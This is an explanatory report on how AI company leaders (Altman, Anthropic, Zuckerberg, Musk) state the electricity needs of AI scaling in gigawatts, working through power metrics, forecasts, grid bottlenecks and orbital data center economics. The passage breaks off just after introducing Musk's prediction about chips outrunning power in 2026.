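# What AI company leaders say about the electricity that scaling needs

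## What a gigawatt claim measures

Since 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) have said that electricity will limit how fast AI can grow. Anthropic's policy report *Build AI in America* (2025) makes the same argument. All four state the need in gigawatts, but their figures are not directly comparable. One figure may be the power that the chips in a building draw, while another may be the power that a set of plants could produce, including some not yet built.

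### Power, energy and a yardstick

A watt measures the rate at which a machine uses electricity or a plant supplies it. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is that rate multiplied by time, so a load of 1 GW that runs through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Company leaders mostly speak in gigawatts, while official statistics mostly use kilowatt-hours or terawatt-hours. Multiplying a constant load in gigawatts by 8.76 gives its annual electricity use in terawatt-hours.

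Americans used a record of about 4.20 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to *Use of electricity*, a page from the US Energy Information Administration. That is 4,200 TWh, or about 480 GW on average. Musk was about right when he told the podcast Cheeky Pint in February 2026 that the country uses half a terawatt on average. Anthropic expected American AI to require 50 GW by 2028, which would be about a tenth of present consumption if it drew all of that power continuously.

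American power plants could in principle produce far more electricity than Americans use. EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* lists 1,281 GW of utility-scale capacity at the end of 2025 and 4,429 TWh of output over the year, an average of about 506 GW. The fleet therefore ran at about 39% of its maximum. Engineers call this ratio the capacity factor, and it varies widely by type of plant. Nuclear reactors made up 7.7% of capacity and 18% of output, so they produced roughly 90% of what they could have. Solar farms had about 151 GW of capacity at the end of the year and produced an average of about 34 GW, less than a quarter of their maximum. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity therefore produces about four times as much electricity over a year as a gigawatt of solar capacity.

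### What the speaker is counting

The smallest power figure for a data center is its IT load, the power drawn by chips, networking and storage. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits. Its *Methodology* converts IT load to facility power at peak by multiplying by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the better-known measure, power usage effectiveness, as the energy a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Google averaged 1.09 on that measure in 2025, meaning that cooling and other overhead added about 9% to the energy its IT equipment used. But a builder has to size the power supply for the hottest afternoon of the year, when cooling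 needs more power than average.

The gap is wide enough to make consistent figures appear to disagree. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) gives the same campus an expected peak load of 1.2 GW. Multiplying 824 MW by 1.4 gives about 1.15 GW, so the two figures probably describe much the same thing.

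Generation capacity is the most power that a set of plants can produce at one time. It is larger still for a company that supplies itself, because the company needs spare generators to cover those down for service. Companies on the grid share that reserve with other customers.

Gigawatt claims also differ in whether they give a total or a yearly addition, and 100 GW a year adds up to 300 GW in three years. Anthropic uses both kinds of figure on one page, where it says that American AI should have 50 GW in place by 2028 and that China added 400 GW to its grid in one year. Musk often speaks in gigawatts per year. He told Cheeky Pint that SpaceX and Tesla were each working towards making 100 GW of solar cells a year, and that within five years the amount of AI launched into space would reach a few hundred gigawatts annually. For comparison, Peterson (2026) reports in *U.S. electricity generation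 in 2025 hit a record, again* that American output rose 2.8% last year, which works out at about 14 GW of extra average supply.

All of these quantities can also describe a plan. An announced project may have neither land nor power. A contracted project has a signed agreement, but a power purchase agreement (a long contract to buy a plant's output) may cover a plant that has been running for decades. Construction is better evidence because it is visible in satellite images, but it can stop. Epoch AI notes that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. Large sites open building by building, so a campus can be "operating" at a fraction of its advertised size.

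*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts AI training campuses at 300 MW to 10 GW, but the top of that range describes plans, and existing sites are much smaller. The largest site by IT power in Epoch AI's list is Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW. Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second, at 946 MW. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers worldwide have a combined 15.1 GW of IT capacity and 19.6 GW of facility power, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a wide margin of error. If the rest are similar, the world's AI data centers have roughly 33 GW of IT capacity.

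Figures for proposed power plants call for the same caution. Mughees and colleagues report that developers of about 1,312 GW of American generation were waiting for a grid connection at the end of 2025, and warn against treating that capacity as available supply. It is more than the total capacity of all the plants now running in the country.

### Musk's example: 330,000 chips

In the Cheeky Pint interview, Musk complained that beginners multiply the power rating of a chip by the number of chips and stop there. His own estimate starts from the GB300, an Nvidia AI chip, and adds networking, ordinary processors and storage. He then adds 40% for cooling during the worst hour of the worst day in Memphis, and 20–25% on top of that because some generators will be out of service. He concludes that 110,000 chips need about 300 MW of generation.

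Dividing 300 MW by 110,000 gives about 2.7 kilowatts (kW) a chip. The two margins multiply to between 1.68 (1.4 × 1.2) and 1.75 (1.4 × 1.25). Dividing by that combined margin leaves about 1.6 kW for the chip and its share of the other IT equipment. Three 300 MW blocks make 330,000 chips and 900 MW, which Musk rounds up to "roughly a gigawatt".

Nvidia also sells "superchips" that each hold two AI chips, and Epoch AI warns that the industry confuses chips with superchips. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, rates the bare chip at 1.4 kW. If Musk had meant superchips, each chip would get less generation than that, so he must mean single chips.

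Musk's total agrees better with other estimates than its parts do. SemiAnalysis estimates 2.12 kW per chip, including its share of the host processor, networking and cooling. Musk's maintenance margin would raise that to about 2.6 kW, close to his 2.7. But Lenovo rates the 72-chip rack it sells at 135 kW, or nearly 1.9 kW a chip, before counting any equipment outside the rack. That is already more than the 1.6 kW left after subtracting Musk's margins from his total. Epoch AI's method adds 14% for the other IT equipment, which brings the figure to 2.1 kW. The table shows both versions for 330,000 chips. The right-hand column uses Epoch AI's cooling ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 and Musk's maintenance margin.

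| What is counted | Implied by Musk's figures | Built up from Lenovo and Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 0.51–0.54 GW | 0.71 GW |
| Facility power at peak | 0.72–0.75 GW | 0.85–0.99 GW |
| Generation capacity, with reserve | 0.90 GW | 1.02–1.23 GW |

So "roughly a gigawatt" is a fair description of the power plants, and may be a little low. The most likely explanation for the mismatch further up is that 40% is too much for cooling, since liquid carries off most of the heat in these racks. xAI may also not expect all its chips to run at full rated power at once. Either way, the same cluster is a half-gigawatt or a one-gigawatt project depending on where the power is measured.

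### Training and inference as electrical loads

Training is the process of making a model, and inference is running it for users. During training, thousands of chips work on one calculation and must keep exchanging results, so developers physically link them in one place. The size of the largest site therefore matters separately from the total across all sites. Anthropic expected a single training run to need a 5 GW data center by 2028. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

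Inference consists of millions of separate requests, so a company can serve them from many smaller data centers. Companies often prefer to do this because being closer to customers reduces delay. Fifty 100 MW data centers in different places are useful for inference even if none of those places could support 5 GW.

Musk told Cheeky Pint that most training now consists of inference done for training, such as a model producing practice answers that it then learns from. If so, this division is somewhat less clear, and companies could probably spread out part of the training load too.

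Training and inference also draw power differently over time. Training is steady over hours, with chips in use about 80% of the time, but its draw swings sharply within a second. *EasyRider* (2026) describes how the chips compute nearly in step and pause together to communicate, and how the draw of an Nvidia H100 falls by 80% almost instantly at each pause. Most generators can't follow such swings across a whole campus, so the site needs batteries or other equipment to smooth them. Inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly activity. Mughees and colleagues point out that an operator usually can't postpone it when power is short, because someone is waiting for the answer.

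### From wanting power to having it

A large AI site involves up to three construction projects: the data center, the power plants that feed it and the transmission lines between them. Anthropic counts six main kinds of permit that can apply to each, for land use and for environmental effects at the federal, state and local levels. Zoning alone can take years. Building a gigawatt-scale data center then takes up to two more years.

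Interconnection is the study, approval and building work that joins a power plant or a large user to the grid. The grid operator models how the new connection would change the flow of power and decides what needs upgrading. According to Gillett, the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for interconnection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Gillett concludes that the country lacks connections more than it lacks electricity. These figures don't cover data centers, which join the grid as customers under different procedures. Musk complains that the study alone takes a year under those procedures.

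Grid operators have reasons to be careful. In July 2026 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused more than 3 GW of data center load to drop off the grid, the largest such event that Mughees and colleagues record. Even so, the rules are changing. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, issued six orders on how grid operators connect users above 50 MW (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). In November PJM, which runs the grid in Northern Virginia and much of the eastern US, proposed to study new users and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

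If the upgrades include a new transmission line, the wait can be much longer. New lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, according to Anthropic, and American makers of transformers and circuit breakers need about three years to deliver. Gas turbines are also scarce, and Musk said in February that they were sold out through 2030.

On-site generation means making the power at or beside the data center, often on the customer's side of the utility meter ("behind the meter"). A site that runs entirely on its own plant doesn't have to wait for an interconnection study or for the utility to build lines and substations. A site that runs partly on its own plant can open some of its buildings early. The law firm Foley's note *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a data center with its own plant could also accept grid service that the operator may interrupt,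 and potentially avoid the wait for expensive upgrades.

The owner still needs turbines and transformers. Gas turbines require an air permit, and states generally have their own approvals for behind-the-meter plants. After permit trouble in Tennessee, xAI built its power plant across the border in Mississippi and then had to run high-voltage lines a few miles back to Memphis. The owner also has to provide the reserve capacity that a grid would otherwise supply, which accounts for Musk's extra 20–25%. Epoch AI finds that data centers that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid at some point, and it looks for the substation when it searches satellite images for new data centers.

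## OpenAI and Anthropic on how much power AI needs

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that AI needs an enormous amount of new power, that the United States can supply it on the ground, and that the government has to help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bases his construction goal on how much AI he thinks people will want. Anthropic uses the size of future training runs to estimate how much power AI will need nationally in 2028.

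### A gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week

In his September 2025 blog post *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman writes that almost everyone will want AI working on their behalf, and that access to it may one day count as a human right. He suggests that 10 GW of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, but that a world with only 10 GW would have to choose between them. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. To avoid such choices, he proposes "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He expects this to take years and gives no date.

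The gigawatts in this goal measure new demand for electricity from data centers filled with chips, and somebody would have to build power plants to meet it. Altman lists power among the areas that need innovation, along with chips, construction and robotics. He says other countries are building new energy production much faster than the United States, and that OpenAI wants to help change that.

That same month he gave OpenAI's staff a larger target of 250 GW of total computing capacity by 2033, about a third of peak American demand, according to an internal note reported in *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* (Gardizy, 2025). OpenAI then expected to finish 2025 with about 2.4 GW, up from 0.23 GW at the start of 2024. Reaching 250 GW eight years later would require growth of about 80% a year. OpenAI's capacity had been tripling every year, which may explain why the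 target seemed possible inside the company. But at a steady 80%, OpenAI would have to add about 110 GW in 2033 alone. If it instead built a gigawatt a week, it would have to reach that rate by early 2029.

Gardizy called the target aspirational and put its cost at $12.5 trillion. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that nobody could build enough on-demand power plants, which in practice means gas plants, in under a decade. That objection does not settle how much solar power and batteries could contribute.

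Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025 that China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51 GW. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year. The target was meant to cover ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old plants as well as AI.

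At a gigawatt a week, OpenAI alone would add 52 GW of data centers a year, about as much as the 51 GW of power plants the United States added in 2024. Data centers usually run at 60–80% of capacity, so these would draw 31–42 GW on average. The plants added in 2024 would supply only about 20 GW at the American fleet's capacity factor of 39%. Lehane's national target of 100 GW of new plants a year would supply about 39 GW, or less if much of it were solar. OpenAI could therefore use nearly all of that power if its data centers were all in the United States. Altman has said only that he wants to build "a lot" of them there.

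Lehane wanted the government to spend money as well as speed up permits. He asked it to extend a tax credit for chip factories to transformers, AI servers and AI data centers. He also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials. Under his proposals, data centers that can cut their use at peak times would get faster grid connections. Labor is also scarce. An analysis that OpenAI commissioned found that the company's five-year plans would need about 20% of the existing workforce of tradespeople such as specialized electricians and mechanics.

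### From $1.4 trillion to $750 billion

OpenAI's later statements are mostly in dollars, which makes its plans harder to follow. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion, 10 GW project with partners including the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Seetharaman (2025), in *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*, reported that by late October Altman was citing commitments of 30 GW for $1.4 trillion. Those 30 GW are nearly as much as the current IT capacity of all the world's AI data centers, roughly 33 GW.

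The $1.4 trillion included deals OpenAI had already announced with Oracle and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week* reports that Altman described the figure as the "total cost of ownership", a term that normally covers running costs as well as construction. The total works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt, but Gardizy estimated that construction alone costs about $50 billion, so either Altman expected costs to fall or the total leaves something out. Altman wanted to bring the price down to about $20 billion per gigawatt over time.

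In February 2026 the figure seemed to shrink by more than half, when *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. In July the projection rose to about $750 billion because of new agreements with cloud providers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in OODAloop's *OpenAI’s planned cloud spending hits $750 billion as computing efforts ramp up* (2026).

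These figures cover different periods. Altman spread the $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (2025), so his figure runs to about 2033. The later two stop at 2030.

| Stated | Amount | What it covers | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct.–Nov. 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Total cost of about 30 GW | Eight years | $175 billion |
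| February 2026 | $600 billion | Planned spending on AI infrastructure | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Projected spending on computing power | To 2030 | $150 billion |

The averages count 2026 to 2030 as five years. A growing company would spend less in the early years than in later ones, so the July figure could fit the original plan. It would leave $650 billion for 2031 to 2033, or about $217 billion a year. The February figure would have left $800 billion for those three years, which would have required spending to rise faster but was still possible. The change from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cut its plans. The reports of the later figures also did not include how many gigawatts the money would buy.

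The company's tone changed. On July 31, nine days after news of the $750 billion, its finance chief Sarah Friar wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that "The objective is not to build the most infrastructure." She wanted the right capacity at the right time, "against credible demand". The Wall Street Journal had reported that spending on computing was causing tension between her and Altman. Friar also stresses efficiency, writing that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut OpenAI's cost of serving its models by 20%.

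Greater efficiency may not reduce the need for power. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reports that the first chip OpenAI designed produced more output per kilowatt at peak than the commercial systems it was compared with. She also cites the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of something in total when it becomes more efficient. She argues that as AI gets cheaper, more work becomes worth giving to it, so people use more of it.

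### Altman in autumn 2026

Altman still treats energy as a central problem. *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (Gnana, 2026) reports that he called it the biggest challenge facing the industry at ADIPEC, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, on November 2, 2026. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026) has the weaker phrase "a major challenge". He also expects AI to help with supply. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "is going to transform the economics of the energy world".

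He had described one way this might happen a few days earlier on Cheeky Pint. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports Altman's idea of "self-replicating data centers", in which AI would control robots that run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and put up more data centers. His host, John Collison, asked whether the real obstacle was permits and parts rather than labor. Altman answered that robots could make more of the parts and solve the shortage "over a long period of time", which would do little for the next few years. He had no comparable answer on permits.

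On the day of the Abu Dhabi conference, OpenAI announced a more modest practical step in *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, saying it would work with utilities so that its future campuses can use less power when the grid is under strain. Local opposition gives it a reason to do so. "Clearly, people hate data centers," Altman had said in August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, quotes this remark alongside a finding that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center near them.

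### How Anthropic reached 50 GW

In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic supports its figure of 50 GW by 2028 in two ways. One starts from training. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It assumed that a handful of American companies would each need about as much for their own best models, which gives 20–25 GW for training, or four to five companies at 5 GW each. It also noted that many people expect inference to use about as much power as training, or more. Doubling the training figure gives 40–50 GW, so "at least 50" requires either five companies or an inference load somewhat larger than the training load.

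Anthropic also compared outside forecasts for 2028. SemiAnalysis forecast in early 2024 that AI would need about 80 GW of IT power worldwide, 56 GW of it in the United States. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, extrapolated from chip production and got 117 GW worldwide. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated 74–132 GW for American data centers of every kind, with AI using most of it. Anthropic added that the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, and concluded that the country must be ready to operate at least 50 GW for AI.

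Anthropic doesn't give a formula for combining these forecasts, but 50 GW is at the low end. SemiAnalysis's American figure is higher even before adding power for cooling, and half of RAND's total would be 58 GW. Anthropic also acknowledged how unstable such forecasts are. In 2023 the equipment maker Schneider Electric predicted that AI would need only 14–19 GW worldwide by 2028.

The calculation depends most on the 5 GW training run. The developers and experts Anthropic cites expected a run of that size between 2028 and 2030, and Anthropic chose the earliest year based on internal projections that the report doesn't give. If the leading companies were still using 2 GW each in 2028, the same arithmetic would give 8–10 GW for training and 16–20 GW in total.

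The 50 GW figure also reflects a policy judgment. Anthropic says the United States must keep pace with the growth of AI worldwide to stay at the frontier. It thinks the country needs 50 GW to keep its lead, and said America was not on track to have it.

Anthropic addressed its requests to the administration, which it believed could act without new powers from Congress. It asked the government to lease military and Energy Department land for data centers so that builders could avoid state and local zoning. It also asked the government to speed up environmental reviews, use existing federal powers to get transmission lines built, and, if necessary, order utilities to connect projects critical to national security. It proposed loans and reserves to ease shortages of turbines and grid equipment. Anthropic wanted approvals finished by 2026 to leave time for construction.

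In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW "over the next several years", repeating its earlier figure but dropping the 2028 date. It also wrote that training a single model would "soon require gigawatts". The new wording appeared in a short statement promising to protect consumers from higher electricity prices, where a precise forecast had less purpose, and Anthropic didn't say that it had changed its mind. But without the date, the forecast can no longer be proven false at the end of 2028.

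### Capacity in late 2026 and forecasts for 2030

The earlier estimate of 33 GW of IT capacity in the world's AI data centers corresponds to about 43 GW of facility power if the sites that Epoch AI lists are typical. That is already at least twice Schneider Electric's forecast for 2028, two years before that date. People who expected AI's power needs to stay modest were wrong, which supports the companies on this point.

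The American share is less certain. If it is between the "almost half" that Anthropic gives for data centers in general and the 70% implied by SemiAnalysis's forecast for AI, the United States has about 20–30 GW of AI facility power. It would have to add another 20–30 GW by the end of 2028 to reach Anthropic's figure. That would take a lot of construction, but the industry has been growing faster than this rough doubling of capacity would require.

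A 5 GW training site by 2028 looks harder. Amazon's Indiana campus, the largest so far, has about 1.2 GW of facility power, and a 5 GW site would need about four times that within two years. Companies could instead train one model across several sites, in which case the total might reach 50 GW without any 5 GW campus.

Forecasts for 2030 are mostly higher still. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs projected at least 100 GW of AI computing capacity in the United States by then, according to a late 2025 article in The Information. OpenAI cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that all American data centers together will exceed 100 GW that year. That total includes data centers not used for AI, so BloombergNEF probably expects less AI capacity than the banks do. The Information also mentions forecasts above 300 GW from RAND and others. It lists them with the American figures, but RAND's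 2028 figure was for the whole world, and its 2030 figure probably is too.

| Forecaster | Region | What it counts | Year | GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric | World | AI | 2028 | 14–19 |
| SemiAnalysis | World | AI, IT load only | 2028 | 80 |
| RAND | World | AI | 2028 | 117 |
| SemiAnalysis | US | AI, IT load only | 2028 | 56 |
| Anthropic | US | AI | 2028 | at least 50 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | US | All data centers | 2028 | 74–132 |
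| JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs | US | AI | 2030 | 100 or more |
| BloombergNEF | US | All data centers | 2030 | over 100 |

Anthropic's 50 GW is in line with these figures, but Altman's 250 GW for a single company is not, even allowing for the three extra years and for sites abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI told investors it had 1.9 GW in 2025. A gigawatt a week is also far faster than the whole industry's recent pace. JPMorgan counted deals for 9 GW of new AI data centers by American companies in 2025, up from 4 GW the year before.

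### Whether self-interest inflates the figures

Both companies benefit when people believe that AI needs a great deal of power. Anthropic published its estimate while arguing for faster permits, and OpenAI published its target while arguing for permits and public money. Large power figures also impress investors, and people in the industry joke about "bragawatts". OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure comes from an April 2026 memo that compared it with 1.4 GW for Anthropic, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

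In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Lehane's requests and worried that the company was working toward government guarantees. Altman replied to such criticism in November 2025 that OpenAI wanted no guarantees for its data centers, and that the government might instead build and own computing infrastructure for itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) objects that loans or guarantees for the whole sector would still shift risk to the public, and that a dominant company like OpenAI would probably gain the most. Lehane's letter partly supports this objection, since the guarantees he asked for would go to manufacturers but the tax credit would go directly to AI data centers.

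The best reply to the charge of exaggeration is that the companies have signed contracts. By September 2025 OpenAI had contracted for about 8 GW by 2028, nearly all of it for servers with Nvidia chips, and planned to pay hundreds of billions of dollars to the cloud providers developing the sites. The next month it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A company that only wanted to impress regulators would have no reason to take on obligations that could ruin it if demand fell short. Gardizy adds that even Nvidia executives were surprised by how fast OpenAI's needs grew.

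Contracts are weaker evidence when the seller is also paying the buyer. Nvidia pledged up to $100 billion towards OpenAI's expansion, and Roytburg (2025) says in *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* that the deal would supply millions of Nvidia's own chips. Critics cited by Seetharaman say such circular deals make growth look larger than it is. OpenAI's commitments also came to only about 30 GW, an eighth of Altman's target for 2033. Even that capacity may not all arrive on schedule, since Friar says technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects go ahead.

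## Zuckerberg and Musk on the limits of the grid

Altman and Anthropic mostly discuss how much power AI will need. Zuckerberg and Musk focus more on what will run out first, and both say power will run out before chips or money. Zuckerberg described a delay that companies would eventually get through. Musk thinks power supplies on Earth can't support AI's growth for much longer, and that companies will soon find it cheaper to put their chips in orbit.

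### Zuckerberg's case in 2024

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said that for several years even companies with plenty of money couldn't buy enough AI chips. He thought that shortage was easing, which was why companies were considering much larger investments. He expected them to run into energy constraints before more spending stopped being worthwhile.

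Zuckerberg's reason was that a very large site needs many years of preparation, because governments heavily regulate both power plants and the transmission lines that have to cross other people's land. Patel asked whether a company with $1 trillion could solve the problem with money, and Zuckerberg answered that he thought the obstacle was time. He said Meta would probably already be building bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

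Many data centers then drew 50 to 100 MW, and a big one might draw 150 MW. Nobody had built a 1 GW data center. Zuckerberg was sure somebody would, but not in the following year, and he seems to have been right. In November 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Satya Nadella* described a single building at Microsoft's new Fairwater sites as more powerful than any other AI data center, and Microsoft expected all of those buildings together to total just over 2 GW. Musk said in February 2026 that xAI had brought a gigawatt online. By late 2026 Amazon's Indiana campus had passed 1 GW of IT load, so the milestone took about two years.

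Meta's plans have since grown a great deal. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced Prometheus, a cluster of more than 1 GW due in 2026, and Hyperion, which could grow to 5 GW over several years. In January 2026 he wrote that Meta planned "tens of gigawatts this decade, and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time". Hundreds of gigawatts would put Meta in the same range as Altman's 250 GW, but Zuckerberg gave no date for reaching that level. These targets are consistent with his 2024 comments, since he never described power as a permanent limit.

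Zuckerberg also found the limit somewhat reassuring. He thought physical constraints made it unlikely that AI would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, so people would have time to adjust.

### Musk's chain of shortages

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said that chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply grew by a few percent a year. He expected that the industry would very soon be making more chips than it could turn on, "maybe even later this year".

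Musk exempted China, which he said was installing more than 1,000 GW of solar panels a year. That figure is much too high. Lehane said China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 from all power sources combined. Musk may have mistaken a total for a yearly figure, since Fortune cites a count of about 1,118 GW for all Chinese solar, including projects still to come. His contrast still holds, because China added about eight times as much capacity as the United States in 2024.

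Musk argued this at greater length on February 5 in the Cheeky Pint interview, which co-host Patel also published as *Elon Musk*. The hosts suggested one source of power after another, and he explained why each was slow. He said utilities take a year to study a connection. A company can avoid the utility by building its own plant, as xAI did, but then it needs gas turbines, which Musk said were sold out through 2030.

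Musk traced the turbine shortage to the fixed vanes and spinning blades that hot gas passes through in a gas turbine. They are hard to cast because they have to keep their shape in extreme heat. He said only three companies in the world cast them, and a buyer can get everything else in a turbine 12 to 18 months sooner. Patel objected that turbine companies could simply make more. Musk told him to try it and see, and said SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make blades and vanes themselves.

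Some developers avoid the backlog by converting engines from retired aircraft into generators. Liu (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, reports that xAI has installed eight of these generators, and cites an analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy who thinks a data center using them can be running in two years. The analyst thinks speed now matters more than cost or efficiency. Buyers who accept worse machines therefore don't have to wait until 2030. They still need fuel, and Liu reports that regulators in New Mexico blocked a permit for a gas pipeline to a large data center, and that Oracle warned the developer in September that it would delay payment if the site wasn't running on time in 2028.

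Solar power would avoid both turbines and fuel. Musk conceded that running his Colossus data center on solar would have been much easier without tariffs. He put the tariffs at several hundred percent, and Fortune reports rates of up to 3,500% on some equipment from Southeast Asia. Musk also complained that American factories make very few solar cells and that getting land and permits takes time.

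The United States has enough land for solar power. At Davos, Musk said that a square of solar panels 100 miles on each side could power the whole country. Patel was slightly less optimistic, estimating that a terawatt of steady solar power, twice what Americans now use, would need about 4 TW of panels and 1% of US land. Musk replied, "Try getting the permits for that." His objection to solar on the ground is therefore about how quickly Americans can build it, and a policy change could weaken that objection.

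Musk's own plans could also weaken his argument. SpaceX and Tesla each plan American factories that would make 100 GW of solar cells a year, which he said at Davos would take about three years. If they performed like today's American solar farms, 200 GW of cells would supply about 45 GW on average. That is more than three times what the whole country added in 2025, and the factories would make another 200 GW of cells every year. If the plans succeed and the cells are used on the ground, it will be hard to argue that the electricity supply there can't grow.

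### Data centers in orbit

Musk wants to send many of those cells to space. He says a panel there produces about five times as much energy as one on the ground, because it is never dark or cloudy and there is no atmosphere to absorb about 30% of the light. That is about right, since American solar farms average less than a quarter of their maximum output. Panels in constant sunlight also need no batteries, and without weather they need little glass and no heavy frame.

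From this, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI in "36 months, but probably closer to 30 months", or between August 2028 and February 2029. At Davos a few weeks earlier, he had said two years, or three at the latest, so his earliest date slipped by about half a year.

Patel began by saying that energy makes up only 10–15% of the cost of owning and running a data center, and that most of the rest is chips, which owners can't repair in orbit. Musk replied that the issue was whether companies could get energy at all. On repairs, he said that chips that fail tend to fail early, so companies can test them on the ground and launch the ones that survive.

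Musk's figures suggest roughly how cheap launches would have to be for orbital data centers to compete with those on the ground. He expects 100 kW of computing per ton, so a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tons. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2026 that a gigawatt of data center cost about $60 billion. If energy makes up 10–15% of the total cost, free power would save roughly $7–11 billion over the life of the site. Launching 10,000 tons would use up those savings at about $300–480 a pound. Musk said at Davos that Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, should get below $100 a pound once every part of it is reusable. Launches would then cost about $2 billion per gigawatt, which leaves several billion dollars for radiators, satellite structures and chips that fail early. At ten times his target price, launches would cost $22 billion, and orbital data centers would clearly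 be more expensive. The launch price matters most in this comparison, although orbit would also save the cost of a building.

According to Liu, Huang has also estimated that a 1 GW site loses about $10 billion in revenue for each quarter it is delayed. Nvidia benefits from a high estimate because it sells the chips, and the figure is for revenue, not profit. But it is as large as the site's entire energy bill, which supports Musk's reply that getting power matters more than its price. Companies on the ground can therefore afford to pay several times the normal price for power that arrives quickly, which makes them less likely to run out of options.

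Cooling is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Musk called space very efficient for cooling because it is cold. That is misleading, because in a vacuum a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. But a surface at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square meter from each side. Radiating a gigawatt would therefore take about 0.7 square kilometers of two-sided radiator, less than the roughly 3 square kilometers of solar panels needed to generate it at 25% efficiency.

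The number of launches is harder to accept. Patel pointed out that 100 GW in orbit would take about 10,000 Starship launches, more than one an hour for a year. Musk answered that airlines fly more often, and that 20 or 30 ships might be enough if each flew every 30 hours or so. He said SpaceX was preparing for 10,000 launches a year, and perhaps 20,000 or 30,000. Thirty ships at that pace would make 8,760 flights a year, and twenty would have to fly every 17 or 18 hours to reach 10,000. In January 2026 SpaceX had not yet shown that it could reuse a whole Starship, which Musk hoped to do within the year.

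Musk forecast that within five years, a few hundred gigawatts of AI would be launched into orbit annually, more than the total on Earth. He admitted that chips would then become the limit. He said a new chip factory takes about five years to reach full production, and that memory worried him even more than processors. Orbit could become the cheapest place for a small amount of computing by early 2029 even if launches are far below the volumes he forecast.

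SpaceX would gain a great deal if Musk were right. Forethought, a research organization, asks how the concentration of power would change if space became the cheapest place to expand and only SpaceX had enough launch capacity.

### Whether chips outran power in 2026

Musk's most easily tested prediction in February was that, towards the end of 2026, companies would start to be unable to turn on chips for large clusters and the chips would be "piling up". He excluded chips in robots and cars, which are spread out and can charge at night.

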